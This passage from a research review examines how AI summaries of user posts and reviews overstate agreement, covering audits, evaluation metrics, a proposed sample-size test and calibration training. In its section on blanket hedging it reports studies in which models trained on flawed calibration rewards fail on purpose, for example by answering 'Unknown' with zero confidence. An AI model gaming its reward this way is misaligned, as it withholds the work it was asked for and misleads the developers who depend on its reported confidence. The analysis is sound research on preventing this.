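Quoting can also expose people. AAPOR forbids its members to disclose information that could identify participants without their permission, including with the help of AI. Anyone who pastes an exact quotation into a search engine may find the account behind it, so a digest that quotes a passenger's complaint to her followers could identify her to every reader. A paraphrase makes this less likely if it leaves out details such as her stop and her employer.

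## Measuring whether summaries overstate agreement

A company that adopts these rules still has to check whether its system follows them. A shop or social network publishes thousands of summaries, too many to review by hand, so it needs a measure that shows how often they overstate agreement and where in the process the errors arise.

### Selection and writing on Weibo

*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, an audit of Weibo's trending-topic summaries, examined separately how the system selects posts and how it summarizes them, which outsiders usually can't do. The researchers could identify the posts behind each summary, so for each of the 2,421 hashtags they used a small language model to score the sentiment of all the posts, the few that Weibo's system selected, and the summary itself. The model's scores usually fall between −2 and 2.

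| Text | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts the system selected | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

Selecting the posts raised the score by 0.06, and writing the summary raised it by 0.59, about nine-tenths of the total increase. If that is right, Weibo would gain little by choosing posts more evenly and should look first at the model that writes the summaries.

The evidence for a bias in selection is weaker than it looks. The researchers found a significant difference between the selected posts and all posts for 1,939 hashtags, or 80 percent. But their test treated the typical score of about nine selected posts as exact, although a score based on so few posts varies a good deal by chance. Even if Weibo had drawn nine posts at random from 266, this test would have found a difference for roughly 70 percent of hashtags.

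The average shift of 0.06 is better evidence, because chance differences mostly cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. If scores within a hashtag typically vary by about one point, random selection would move the average by less than 0.01. So the system probably favored positive posts, but only slightly.

Chance can't explain the larger gap either, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0.56 to 0.62. The sentiment model might explain some of it. Summaries use more formal prose than the short, informal posts they describe, so a model that rates formal prose as more positive would produce a gap even if every summary were faithful. Researchers could check this by asking people to write neutral summaries of the same posts and scoring them with the same model.

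A mean score also measures tone rather than agreement. If 60 percent of posts score 2 and 40 percent score −2, the average is 0.4, the same as if every post scored 0.4. The audit therefore shows that Weibo's summaries were too positive, but not that they overstated how many people agreed. Its findings may not apply to other platforms, because the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online.

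The researchers also looked for an effect on later posts by comparing 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that didn't, before and after each hashtag last appeared on Weibo's list of trending searches. Positive summaries were associated with a change of −0.04 in sentiment and negative ones with a change of 0.01. The 95 percent intervals, about −0.12 to 0.04 and −0.10 to 0.13, both include zero and rule out a large effect. But users at the time had to scroll to a folded summary and tap it, so many may never have read one. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of offering a summary, which may differ from the effect of reading one.

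### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

Another way to test a summary is to ask people whether it includes their own opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this with a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 people in the US wrote an answer, and five AI models summarized samples of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how well it represented that opinion. These judges didn't have to read hundreds of answers, because they only needed to know their own opinion.

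The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings, then used it to grade summaries by 18 models. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To study minority opinions, researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries were less representative of the people who said yes, by up to 0.08 for the question on tariffs and about 0.02 for the one on how AI changes people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the judges' five-point scale and slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models.

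The researchers also used software to pick out answers with unusual content. These scored 0.03 lower than other answers on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the lower scores.

People who felt they were in the minority and people who gave unusual answers overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person who felt in the minority had written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, as many others had. Someone who used AI to help brew kombucha gave a rare answer but did not feel in the minority.

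A low score for a rare opinion isn't always a fault, since a short summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably leave it out. But the summary overstates agreement if the remaining text implies that everyone agrees. This can happen even when the score is high, because a supporter of tariffs might feel well represented by "some people support the tariffs" whether supporters made up 2 percent of the answers or 45 percent.

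### How well AI judges agree with people

Companies often have one model grade another's output because human judges are slow and expensive, but DeliberationBank suggests caution. When general-purpose models rated the same summaries, their ratings correlated with people's above 0.4 on no quality. In an overall comparison, the best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20, while DeliberationJudge reached 0.48.

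This may be partly because only one person rated each item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, on three other benchmarks for AI judges, human raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items for every criterion. If the ratings of two people with the same opinion correlate at 0.25, even a judge that predicted the average rating perfectly would correlate at only 0.5 with one person's rating. Still, DeliberationJudge did much better on the same ratings, so the general-purpose models must have missed something predictable.

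DeliberationJudge is a rough measure. When it ranked five models by how well they represented people's opinions, its ranking correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily happen by chance with only five models. The minority gaps depend on its scores, but they are more credible because they appeared under both definitions of a minority and for most of the models.

DeliberationBank also varied the sample size, giving models between 10 and 300 opinions. Average scores rose until about 100 opinions and then leveled off. But it scored every summary on the same four qualities, none of which shows whether a summary of 10 opinions was more cautious than a summary of 300.

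### Malon's prevalence score

An older measure comes closer to counting. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, argued that a statement in a summary should have the support of many reviews, whereas earlier checks of faithfulness were satisfied with one. The formula for a summary with S statements about R reviews is:

prevalence = (1 ÷ (R × S)) × Σ τ_k × ρ_k × s_k

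Here s_k is the number of reviews that support statement k, according to a model trained to classify whether one text implies another. The other two factors are masks, each either 1 or 0. The first, τ_k, is 0 if the statement is trivial, meaning that it follows from a sentence saying only that the reviewer bought the product, such as "I bought a kettle." The second, ρ_k, is 0 if an earlier statement in the summary already implies this one. Without the masks, a system could raise its score by repeating the most popular opinion or by including trivial statements.

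Suppose a kettle has four reviews:

- "Boils fast and looks nice."
- "Boils fast, but the lid sticks."
- "Boils fast. Too loud."
- "The lid sticks."

A summary makes four statements about it.

| Statement | Supporting reviews | Mask | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle boils fast. | 3 | None | 3 |
| The lid sticks. | 2 | None | 2 |
| It heats water quickly. | 3 | Repeated | 0 |
| It is a kettle. | 4 | Trivial | 0 |

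The score is 5 ÷ 16, or 0.31. Without the masks it would be 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. Deleting the two useless statements raises the score to 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63, as it should. But also deleting the complaint about the lid raises it to 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, even though half of the reviewers made that complaint.

Malon applied the measure to 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each.

| How the summary was made | Prevalence |
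|---|---|
| People wrote it | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Sentences drawn at random from the reviews | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Four automatic systems of the time | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| A greedy search for well-supported sentences | 0.47 |

The greedy search started with the review sentence that had support from the most reviews, then kept adding the next most supported sentence that added something new, until the text was about as long as a human summary. On average, nearly four of the eight reviews supported each of its sentences, compared with fewer than two for a human summary. Malon's explanation is that people can't remember, compare and count all the opinions they read. If so, human summaries are a poor standard for judging how common an opinion is, even with only eight reviews.

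The search had an unfair advantage, though, because the same model chose its sentences and later scored them. That model was right only about 80 percent of the time, averaged over supported and unsupported statements, so some of the chosen sentences probably scored well because of its errors. Malon also found a few greedy summaries that contradicted themselves, and warned that a system built to report common opinions could overlook reports of a product catching fire.

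### Why the score doesn't check quantities

A summary scores higher on Malon's measure if it chooses common opinions, but not if it says how common they are. Suppose a summary says, "Three of the four reviewers say the kettle boils fast." This is true and informative, but on a strict reading it scores zero because no single review implies it. "The kettle boils fast" scores 0.75. The measure would therefore favor generic claims, which models already overuse when they summarize science.

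A lenient test of support can miss overstated agreement. Malon counted a review as support if the model gave at least a 4 percent probability that it implied the statement. With a cutoff that low, "some reviewers", "most reviewers" and "all reviewers" might all pass. The score also doesn't depend on sample size, because three supporting reviews out of four and 3,000 out of 4,000 both give 0.75.

Later measures fill some of these gaps. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses GPT-4.1 to label each opinion in film reviews as a minority view, a majority view or part of an even split. GPT-4.1 then checks whether a summary distorts the "implied prevalence" of these opinions and scores it out of 10. When models wrote summaries directly from the reviews, GPT-5 scored 6.8 and a small Llama model scored 1.3, partly because the Llama model sometimes produced computer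 code instead of a summary.

Another result casts doubt on what this score measures. In one version of the system, the writing model received only a verdict on each aspect of the film, such as "positive" for the acting, and not the reviews themselves. That verdict could mean that 55 percent of critics liked the acting, or 95 percent. Yet the Llama and Qwen models that wrote from these verdicts scored between 6.6 and 7.0, about the same as GPT-5 did with the full reviews. The judge apparently based its scores mostly on whether summaries got the direction of opinion right.

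Other researchers check whether summaries preserve the balance between praise and criticism. *Less Is More?* (2025) had people choose the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions was closer to that of the reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) checked whether a summary covered the same proportion of the positive opinions as of the negative ones. A summary that included 80 percent of the negative opinions and 50 percent of the positive ones counted as leaning negative.

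Both tests count distinct opinions rather than people. If nine passengers complain about the early bus and three others each praise something different, that counts as one negative opinion and three positive ones. A summary that gives all four opinions equal space would pass both tests, but it would look three-quarters positive even though nine of the twelve posts were negative.

*Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) treats prevalence as a separate quality in key point analysis, which groups arguments under short statements. Two AI judges scored an older dataset's groupings 2.1 and 2.2 for prevalence, and new groupings of the same debates 5.0 and 4.9. Better groupings help with counting, but a system that counts correctly can still overstate agreement by writing "people agree".

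*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives AI judges a checklist that covers a summary's wording, including whether it keeps the magnitude of any frequencies in the source and whether it generalizes a specific group's claim to a "broader consensus". These checks suit a news article that contains a poll result. But they rely on frequencies stated in the source, and passengers' posts don't state how many other passengers are angry.

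*FactSim* (2026) extracts short facts from a summary and its source reviews and measures how similar they are, but it does not check the quantity the summary states. Systems that count opinions before writing, such as *REFER* (2025), compare the summary with a table of frequencies, but only as part of producing the summary, not as an independent test.

### A proposed test of sample size

None of these studies tests whether a summary's wording changes as it should when the number of people holding an opinion changes but their share stays the same. Such a test might look like this.

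Researchers would invent about 100 companies, so that the summarizing system couldn't draw on training data about real ones, and give each company 200,000 customers. For each company, they would assemble posts that are clearly angry or clearly not, and have people check a random sample of the labels. The system would receive 5, 50 or 5,000 posts, always with the same share of angry ones. In the basic version, the researchers would tell the system that the company selected the customers at random and that everyone selected replied. The Wilson interval then gives a plausible range for the share of all customers who are angry.

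| Customers drawn at random | 60 percent of posts angry | 80 percent of posts angry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 to 88 percent | 38 to 96 percent |
| 50 | 46 to 72 percent | 67 to 89 percent |
| 5,000 | 59 to 61 percent | 79 to 81 percent |

If 80 percent of posts are angry, a sample of 50 is enough to support "most customers are angry". If 60 percent are angry, 50 posts are not enough, but 5,000 are. Testing with both percentages would catch a system that switches to "most" above a fixed number of posts.

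Five posts make a much shorter prompt than 5,000, so the researchers should control for length by padding the shorter prompts with posts on other subjects. They should also make a second version of each set, with pleased posts in place of angry ones. If a system writes "most customers are angry" but only "some customers are pleased" on equally strong evidence, its wording reflects a prior bias about customers.

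### Adding copies and changing the source

Next, the researchers would vary how many people the posts come from. In one set, 50 people write one post each. In another, five people each post the same text ten times, and the summary should make the same claims about customers as it would from five posts. In a third, 50 people paste an identical complaint, and they still count as 50 angry customers.

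Experiments on factual claims suggest that many systems would fail. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed false claims about invented people to four models and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
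|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 0 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 62 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 0 |

For the two smaller models, copies from different outlets worked almost like independent confirmation, and a note saying they shared a source made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and deciding whether a claim is true differs from describing how many people hold an opinion. The experiment also shows why padding matters, since Llama's acceptance rate fell from 71 to 40 percent when Metales and colleagues placed the three copies among seven reports on other subjects, although the evidence was the same.

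Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that successive pieces of evidence had less influence together than the sum of their separate effects. Ten copies of a complaint might therefore inflate a summary much less than ten independent complaints would.

The test should score what a system writes, not whether it can recognize repeated evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognize that medical papers came from the same clinical trial and still give them too much weight. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to account for repetition reduced its influence but didn't make their preferences consistent.

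Systems can also discount agreement too much. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how far each source's reports depended on one another. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. Suppose all six agree, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the reports err independently, their shared answer has a 98 percent chance of being right. A model that counts each source only once would put that chance at 78 percent.

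When instructed to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases with independent reports, but their estimates moved further from the correct ones, which shows that following a rule perfectly can make a summary worse. The proposed test would reveal this error because it includes 50 people who paste the same complaint, and a system that removes all duplicate text would count them as one person.

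Matched pairs make such errors easier to trace. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) pairs a copied report with one that has the same author and result but is presented as a new measurement. A test of summaries could use two sets of 50 posts that are identical except for the account names. Any consistent difference between the summaries would then come from how the system counts people.

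For the last change, the researchers would keep the posts but replace the sentence about random selection with "These people chose to post." Even 5,000 posts would then be little evidence about the other 195,000 customers. If 4,000 of the posts are angry, the share among all customers could be anywhere from 2 to 99.5 percent. The system should still report that four in five posts were angry, but stop making claims about customers in general.

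### From words to shares

To score a summary, the researchers need to know what share of customers it conveys is angry. They could show it to a few hundred readers, without the posts, and ask for the lowest and highest number of customers out of 100 who could be angry if the summary is right. The median low and high answers would give a range. Readers should see the whole summary, because the meaning of "many" depends on context and a caveat in the next sentence may change the claim.

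An AI judge would be cheaper than human readers but might interpret the words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood. Researchers would have to check whether the same is true of "most" and "some." *SelfReflect* (2025) describes a possible method, in which a model splits a summary into mutually exclusive statements, attaches the stated or implied probability to each, and adds "I don't know" where the text expresses uncertainty. Researchers could use a judge like this for routine testing once its ranges matched those of human readers.

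### Penalizing both overclaiming and needless hedging

A test that penalized only overclaiming would be easy to pass, because a system could write "customers have various opinions" every time. The score therefore has to compare the range readers infer from the summary with the range the evidence supports, and penalize errors in both directions.

At each end of the range, the summary gets one penalty point for every percentage point by which it rules out shares that the evidence allows, and a quarter of a point for every percentage point by which it leaves open shares that the evidence excludes. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. The smaller penalty for vagueness reflects a judgment that a false claim does more harm than a missing one.

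A summary that doesn't mention the opinion counts as allowing any share of people to hold it, from 0 to 100 percent. Without that rule, a system could avoid the penalty by leaving the opinion out. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) similarly allows a text to be positive, negative or silent on each point.

The table uses invented reader ranges to compare three strategies when 80 percent of the posts are angry. "Most customers are angry" conveys a range of 55 to 90 percent, and a summary that always hedges conveys 0 to 100 percent. The adaptive system conveys 30 to 95 percent for five posts, 55 to 90 percent for 50, and 75 to 85 percent for 5,000. For the self-selected posts, it conveys 10 to 95 percent because some readers generalize despite its warning.

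| Evidence | Always "most customers" | Always hedges | Adapts to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random customers | 23 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 50 random customers | 3.3 | 19.5 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 random customers | 8.3 | 24.5 | 2 |
| 5,000 people who chose to post | 62.5 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| Average | 24.3 | 13.8 | 5.2 |

Saying "most customers are angry" based on five random customers rules out shares of 38 to 55 percent and 90 to 96 percent, a total of 23 percentage points that the evidence allows. Hedging about 5,000 random customers is about as bad, because it leaves open 98 percentage points that the evidence excludes.

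The quarter-point penalty for vagueness is a choice that affects the results. If vagueness were penalized as heavily as overclaiming, the system that always hedges would average 55 and the one that always writes "most customers" would average 33, which reverses their order. The adaptive system would still do best, at about 11. Researchers should publish results for several penalties, and a company could pick the one that fits its product, since needless vagueness is more dangerous about a heater that catches fire than about a bus timetable.

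The researchers should also report how each system's wording changes between conditions, because an average can hide a system that ignores sample size. With 80 percent of posts angry, the supported range shrinks from 58 percentage points for five random customers to 2 points for 5,000. If readers' ranges shrink by 28 points, the system has made half of the right adjustment. A system that writes the same sentence for both samples has made no adjustment, even if the sentence suits one of them. If there are more posts only because the same five people repeat themselves ten times, the right adjustment is zero.

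Testers know the correct answer for clean, invented posts, but these posts leave out the sarcasm and ambiguity that real systems have to handle. Passing would show only that a system can match its words to evidence it has understood. A company would still need to compare its real digests with posts that people have labeled, as an employee did for the 12 timetable posts.

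## Training and system design that reduce overclaiming

If such a test shows that a company's system writes "most customers are angry" whether it has read five posts or 5,000, the company can retrain the model or change the model's input. Retraining may have to undo a habit that earlier training created.

### How preference training can favor bold summaries

Developers usually train a language model on people's preferences before releasing it. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

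A rater comparing two digests of 300 posts is unlikely to read the posts. A rater who hasn't read them will see mainly a difference in style between "Passengers are furious about losing the early bus" and "Nine of the 12 posts we read were angry", and may well choose the livelier one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate an answer may fall back on cues such as length. Checking a summary properly takes effort even when there are few sources. In one test for *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, raters had to read every review before choosing the fairer of two summaries. Partly for this reason, the test used products with only eight reviews each, and the raters still agreed only moderately.

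Raters also seem to dislike hedging more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) analyzed texts that human raters had chosen or rejected and found emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" slightly more often in the rejected ones. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones even less. A bias against hedges is therefore enough to favor a plain statement such as "Passengers are furious."

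Reward models can also reward unjustified confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even when the answer had been rejected in the original comparison.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

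Fein and colleagues improved reward models' scoring with a fairly simple repair. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. The repaired models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they hadn't. Such repairs can go too far, though. Several newer models that developers had trained not to favor long answers gave correct answers lower scores for being long.

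Human raters are one cause of overclaiming, and the training of preference models can add to it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a preference model for several biases and found that it disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of comparisons. The paper traces such biases to quirks in the training data, which standard training magnifies.

These experiments mostly used questions with right answers, and "nine of the 12 posts" is a precise statement rather than a hedge, so raters might like it. A company could improve its preference data by showing raters the counts next to each pair of digests, so they can see which one exaggerates. Apple's human editors, whose corrections helped train its review summaries, would need the same counts to correct a wrong proportion.

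### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and added a Brier penalty:

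reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose that in 60 percent of cases like the timetable, a survey later shows that most passengers are angry. If the model states 95 percent, its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or 0.3625. If it states 60 percent, the loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. In general, when a claim is true with probability p:

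expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first part by stating a different confidence. The second part is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Scoring rules under which a model does best by stating the true probability are called proper.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference. For a claim with a 60 percent chance of being true, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60 percent confidence and only 0.40 for stating 100 percent. Training with that penalty would push the model toward certainty.

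Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering each question required two specific paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. The model had to detect when its evidence was incomplete, much as a summarizer should detect when it has only a few posts.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on six unfamiliar datasets |
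|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40 percent | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63 percent | 37 points | 46 points |
| Brier penalty added | 62 percent | 3 points | 21 points |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructions reduced error much less. Telling the model trained only on right answers to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 9 points even without such an analysis.

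The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error was 21 points, less than half of what ordinary training produced but still large. In a second experiment, training on mathematics cut the error on mathematics from 26 points to 10, but the error on other subjects was still 25 points. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence levels for contradictory answers also added up to more than 100 percent. A summarizer with that fault might be 70 percent sure that most passengers are angry and 50 percent sure that most are not. Training on trivia or mathematics is therefore unlikely to be enough for a system that describes public opinion.

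Other researchers have varied the method. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier penalty directly to the probabilities the model gives to different confidence levels. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of reward from how certain users need to be before they act. Some people will act on a claim that is 55 percent likely to be true, while others need 95 percent. If developers don't know which users a model will have, they can average the reward over all these thresholds. When every threshold is equally common, the average amounts to a reward for correctness plus a Brier penalty. This suits a public digest because its readers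 include passengers choosing a bus and managers deciding whether to restore one.

### When a reward teaches blanket hedging

Penalizing miscalibration can backfire if the reward includes nothing else. A model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with only this kind of penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Under rewards with this loophole, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The equivalent in a digest would be writing "It is unclear how passengers feel" no matter how many passengers the company had surveyed.

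Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but only if the penalty isn't too heavy. If the penalty has weight k, an honest model's expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. With k = 1 this equals p², so an honest attempt is never worse than failing on purpose. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is between zero and one-half, and the model does better by failing on purpose. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, doubling the weight halved accuracy on the hardest questions, from 20 to 10 percent, while accuracy on the easiest fell from 63 to 53 percent.

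A company that considers overclaiming worse than vagueness might prefer a training reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards that don't encourage models to fail deliberately. The rewards shifted models' confidence in the intended direction, and most had little effect on accuracy. But on one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easier questions was 33 percent with the most cautious reward, compared with 53 percent with the ordinary reward.

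Summaries have another loophole because the model can choose what to claim. One sincere post is enough to make "At least one passenger is angry" certain, so the model could state it with 100 percent confidence and earn the full reward. Developers would need to set the question in advance, for example by asking the model for the probability that most passengers are angry, or also penalize vague claims, as in the scoring proposed for the test of sample size.

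### Where the true answers could come from

Trivia questions come with answers, but a company seldom knows what share of its passengers are angry. It could estimate that share by surveying a random sample of passengers in the same week that it collects passengers' posts on the same question. Each set of posts, paired with its survey result, would then be one training example. A survey of 1,200 passengers has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to score most claims about a majority.

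Once the company has the survey result, it may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, developers can train on the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum with less random variation. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) is closer to what a summarizer needs for claims about shares, such as 50 percent angry, 30 percent pleased and 20 percent indifferent, because its method trains models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of a single answer.

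Surveys are expensive, and a transport company may change its timetable only twice a year. Checking a model's estimates against posts it hasn't read is cheaper. Developers can show the model 12 of 300 posts, ask what share of all 300 are angry, and count the angry posts to check its answer. Large review collections make this practical. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) released 11.8 million reviews of 92,000 products, an average of about 128 per product, with the opinions already extracted.

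This exercise would teach a model how much the sentiment in 12 posts can differ from that in 300, but nothing about people who never posted. The model needs the surveys to learn about them, and even the surveys can only help so much, because the same 300 posts could come from a public in which 67 percent are angry or one in which 20 percent are. No amount of training on text would let a model tell which public the posts came from.

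A model trained on many pairs can learn how much posts usually exaggerate. Its estimates would be right on average across timetable changes, but its "60 percent" could be far off for this one. The usual exaggeration can also change. It grew between January and May in the 2021 vaccine surveys, so a model trained on January's errors would have corrected too little in May.

### Fair coverage and correct quantities

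Another line of training aims to stop summaries from neglecting one side. The method in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, called FairPO, creates its own preference data instead of asking raters:

1. The model summarizes a set of reviews, and software works out which sentiment the summary covers too much and which too little.
2. The software removes a tenth of the reviews, taken from the overcovered sentiment, and the model writes a new summary. It does the same for the undercovered sentiment.
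3. The software scores all three summaries for even coverage of the full set. The best becomes the preferred example and the worst the rejected one.
4. Training moves the model toward the preferred examples. Pairs that would correct a lean across the whole collection count for more.

In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using product reviews and political posts, FairPO reduced unevenness within single summaries by 12 to 21 percent and the systematic lean across many summaries by more than 60 percent. Automated evaluation showed no loss of quality. Simply prompting the models for fairness also made coverage more even, but badly damaged the quality of two models' summaries.

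Human raters compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer than the one from ordinary preference tuning in 18 pairs and less fair in nine. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker by a simple sign test, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if neither method were better.

A summary can cover each opinion fairly and still misrepresent how common it is. A digest with one sentence on nine complaints about the early bus and one on three posts praising the later buses would get a perfect coverage score but read like an even split. Adding "nine of the 12 posts" would correct that impression, but it might lower the score because no single post implies a count, which is also a problem with Malon's measure. Training a model to maximize coverage could therefore teach it to leave out the numbers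 readers need.

### Systems that attach a count to each point

Some systems count opinions before writing a summary. Key point analysis, for example, reduces a large collection of comments to short statements and matches each comment to the statements it supports. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues at IBM automated this method and reported that the automatic version performed about as well as a human expert. It also gave promising results on municipal surveys and user reviews, although they had trained the matching models on debate arguments.

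*Every Bite Is an Experience* (2021) adapted the method to business reviews. For a hotel with 2,662 reviews, the system produced a table of ten positive and ten negative points, each with the percentage of reviews that supported it. This format would have prevented Amazon's tennis ball problem, because readers can see whether a complaint came from 0.2 percent of reviews or 20 percent.

The accuracy of the percentages depends on how well the system matches review sentences to key points. *Aspect-based Key Point Analysis for Quantitative Summarization of Reviews* (Tang, Zhang and Dinh) notes that matching whole sentences can produce wrong counts, and that several key points may express the same opinion. Its system organizes the points by aspect, such as service or location. *Prompted Aspect Key Point Analysis for Quantitative Review Summarization* (2024) uses a prompted language model for this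 work and reports more accurate counts. *QQSUM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends counting to answers to shoppers' questions, and its quantities were more accurate than those of other systems that retrieve reviews.

Even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count of a rare complaint. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reviews mention a broken strap. A classifier finds 90 percent of them, or 180, but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 9,800, or 294. It reports 474 complaints, more than twice the real number, and reading more reviews would not improve the ratio.

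A company that knew both error rates exactly could calculate the true share. It would subtract the 3 percent false-alarm rate from the observed 4.74 percent and divide by 0.87, the difference between the two rates, which gives 2 percent. But if it had estimated the false-alarm rate from six mistakes in 200 hand-checked reviews, the Wilson interval would run from 1.4 to 6.4 percent, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to almost 4 percent. Having someone read the 474 flagged reviews would be more reliable and would take a few hours.

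Many systems use counts only to choose topics. Boytsov and colleagues describe one that extracts pairs of aspects and sentiments from each review, picks the most frequent aspects and gives the writing model a sample of reviews about them. They tested it with real shoppers in a large online experiment. This design should keep a complaint about smell from seven people out of a summary of thousands of reviews, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the summary states whether an included complaint came from 5 percent of reviewers or 50 percent.

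### Asking a model to count first

The easiest way to get a model to count opinions is to ask in the prompt. The prompt in *REFER* tells a model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies. The idea comes from psychological research showing that people often reason better about "nine out of 12" than about "75 percent". *REFER* tests the prompt on five models, using sets of eight product reviews or 30 political posts. Some sets were evenly split and others had a three-to-one majority.

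Counting first helped most when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, to be fair or to act as an unbiased person. These instructions made little difference on their own. Dividing the work among several AI agents gave mixed results. Counting first was unreliable with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one example, that model skipped the counting and went straight to its assessment, while the version with 70 billion parameters counted as instructed.

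Models did best when the researchers put the true counts in the prompt. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in getting the numbers, and that separate software should do the counting where possible. But the study measured the share of each summary given to each side, so a summary could score well without stating any number. The word "balanced" in the prompt is also risky, since a model could take it to mean giving nine angry posts and three calm ones equal space.

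### The Sheffield belief-merging pipeline

In January 2026, researchers at the University of Sheffield took counting out of the writing model's hands altogether. The pipeline in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* works on film reviews in three steps:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
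2. Software considers all 128 possible combinations of seven verdicts, adds up how far each one disagrees with the critics, and picks the combination with the lowest total. If several tie, it averages them.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth", and then combines the sentences into a paragraph. It doesn't see the reviews.

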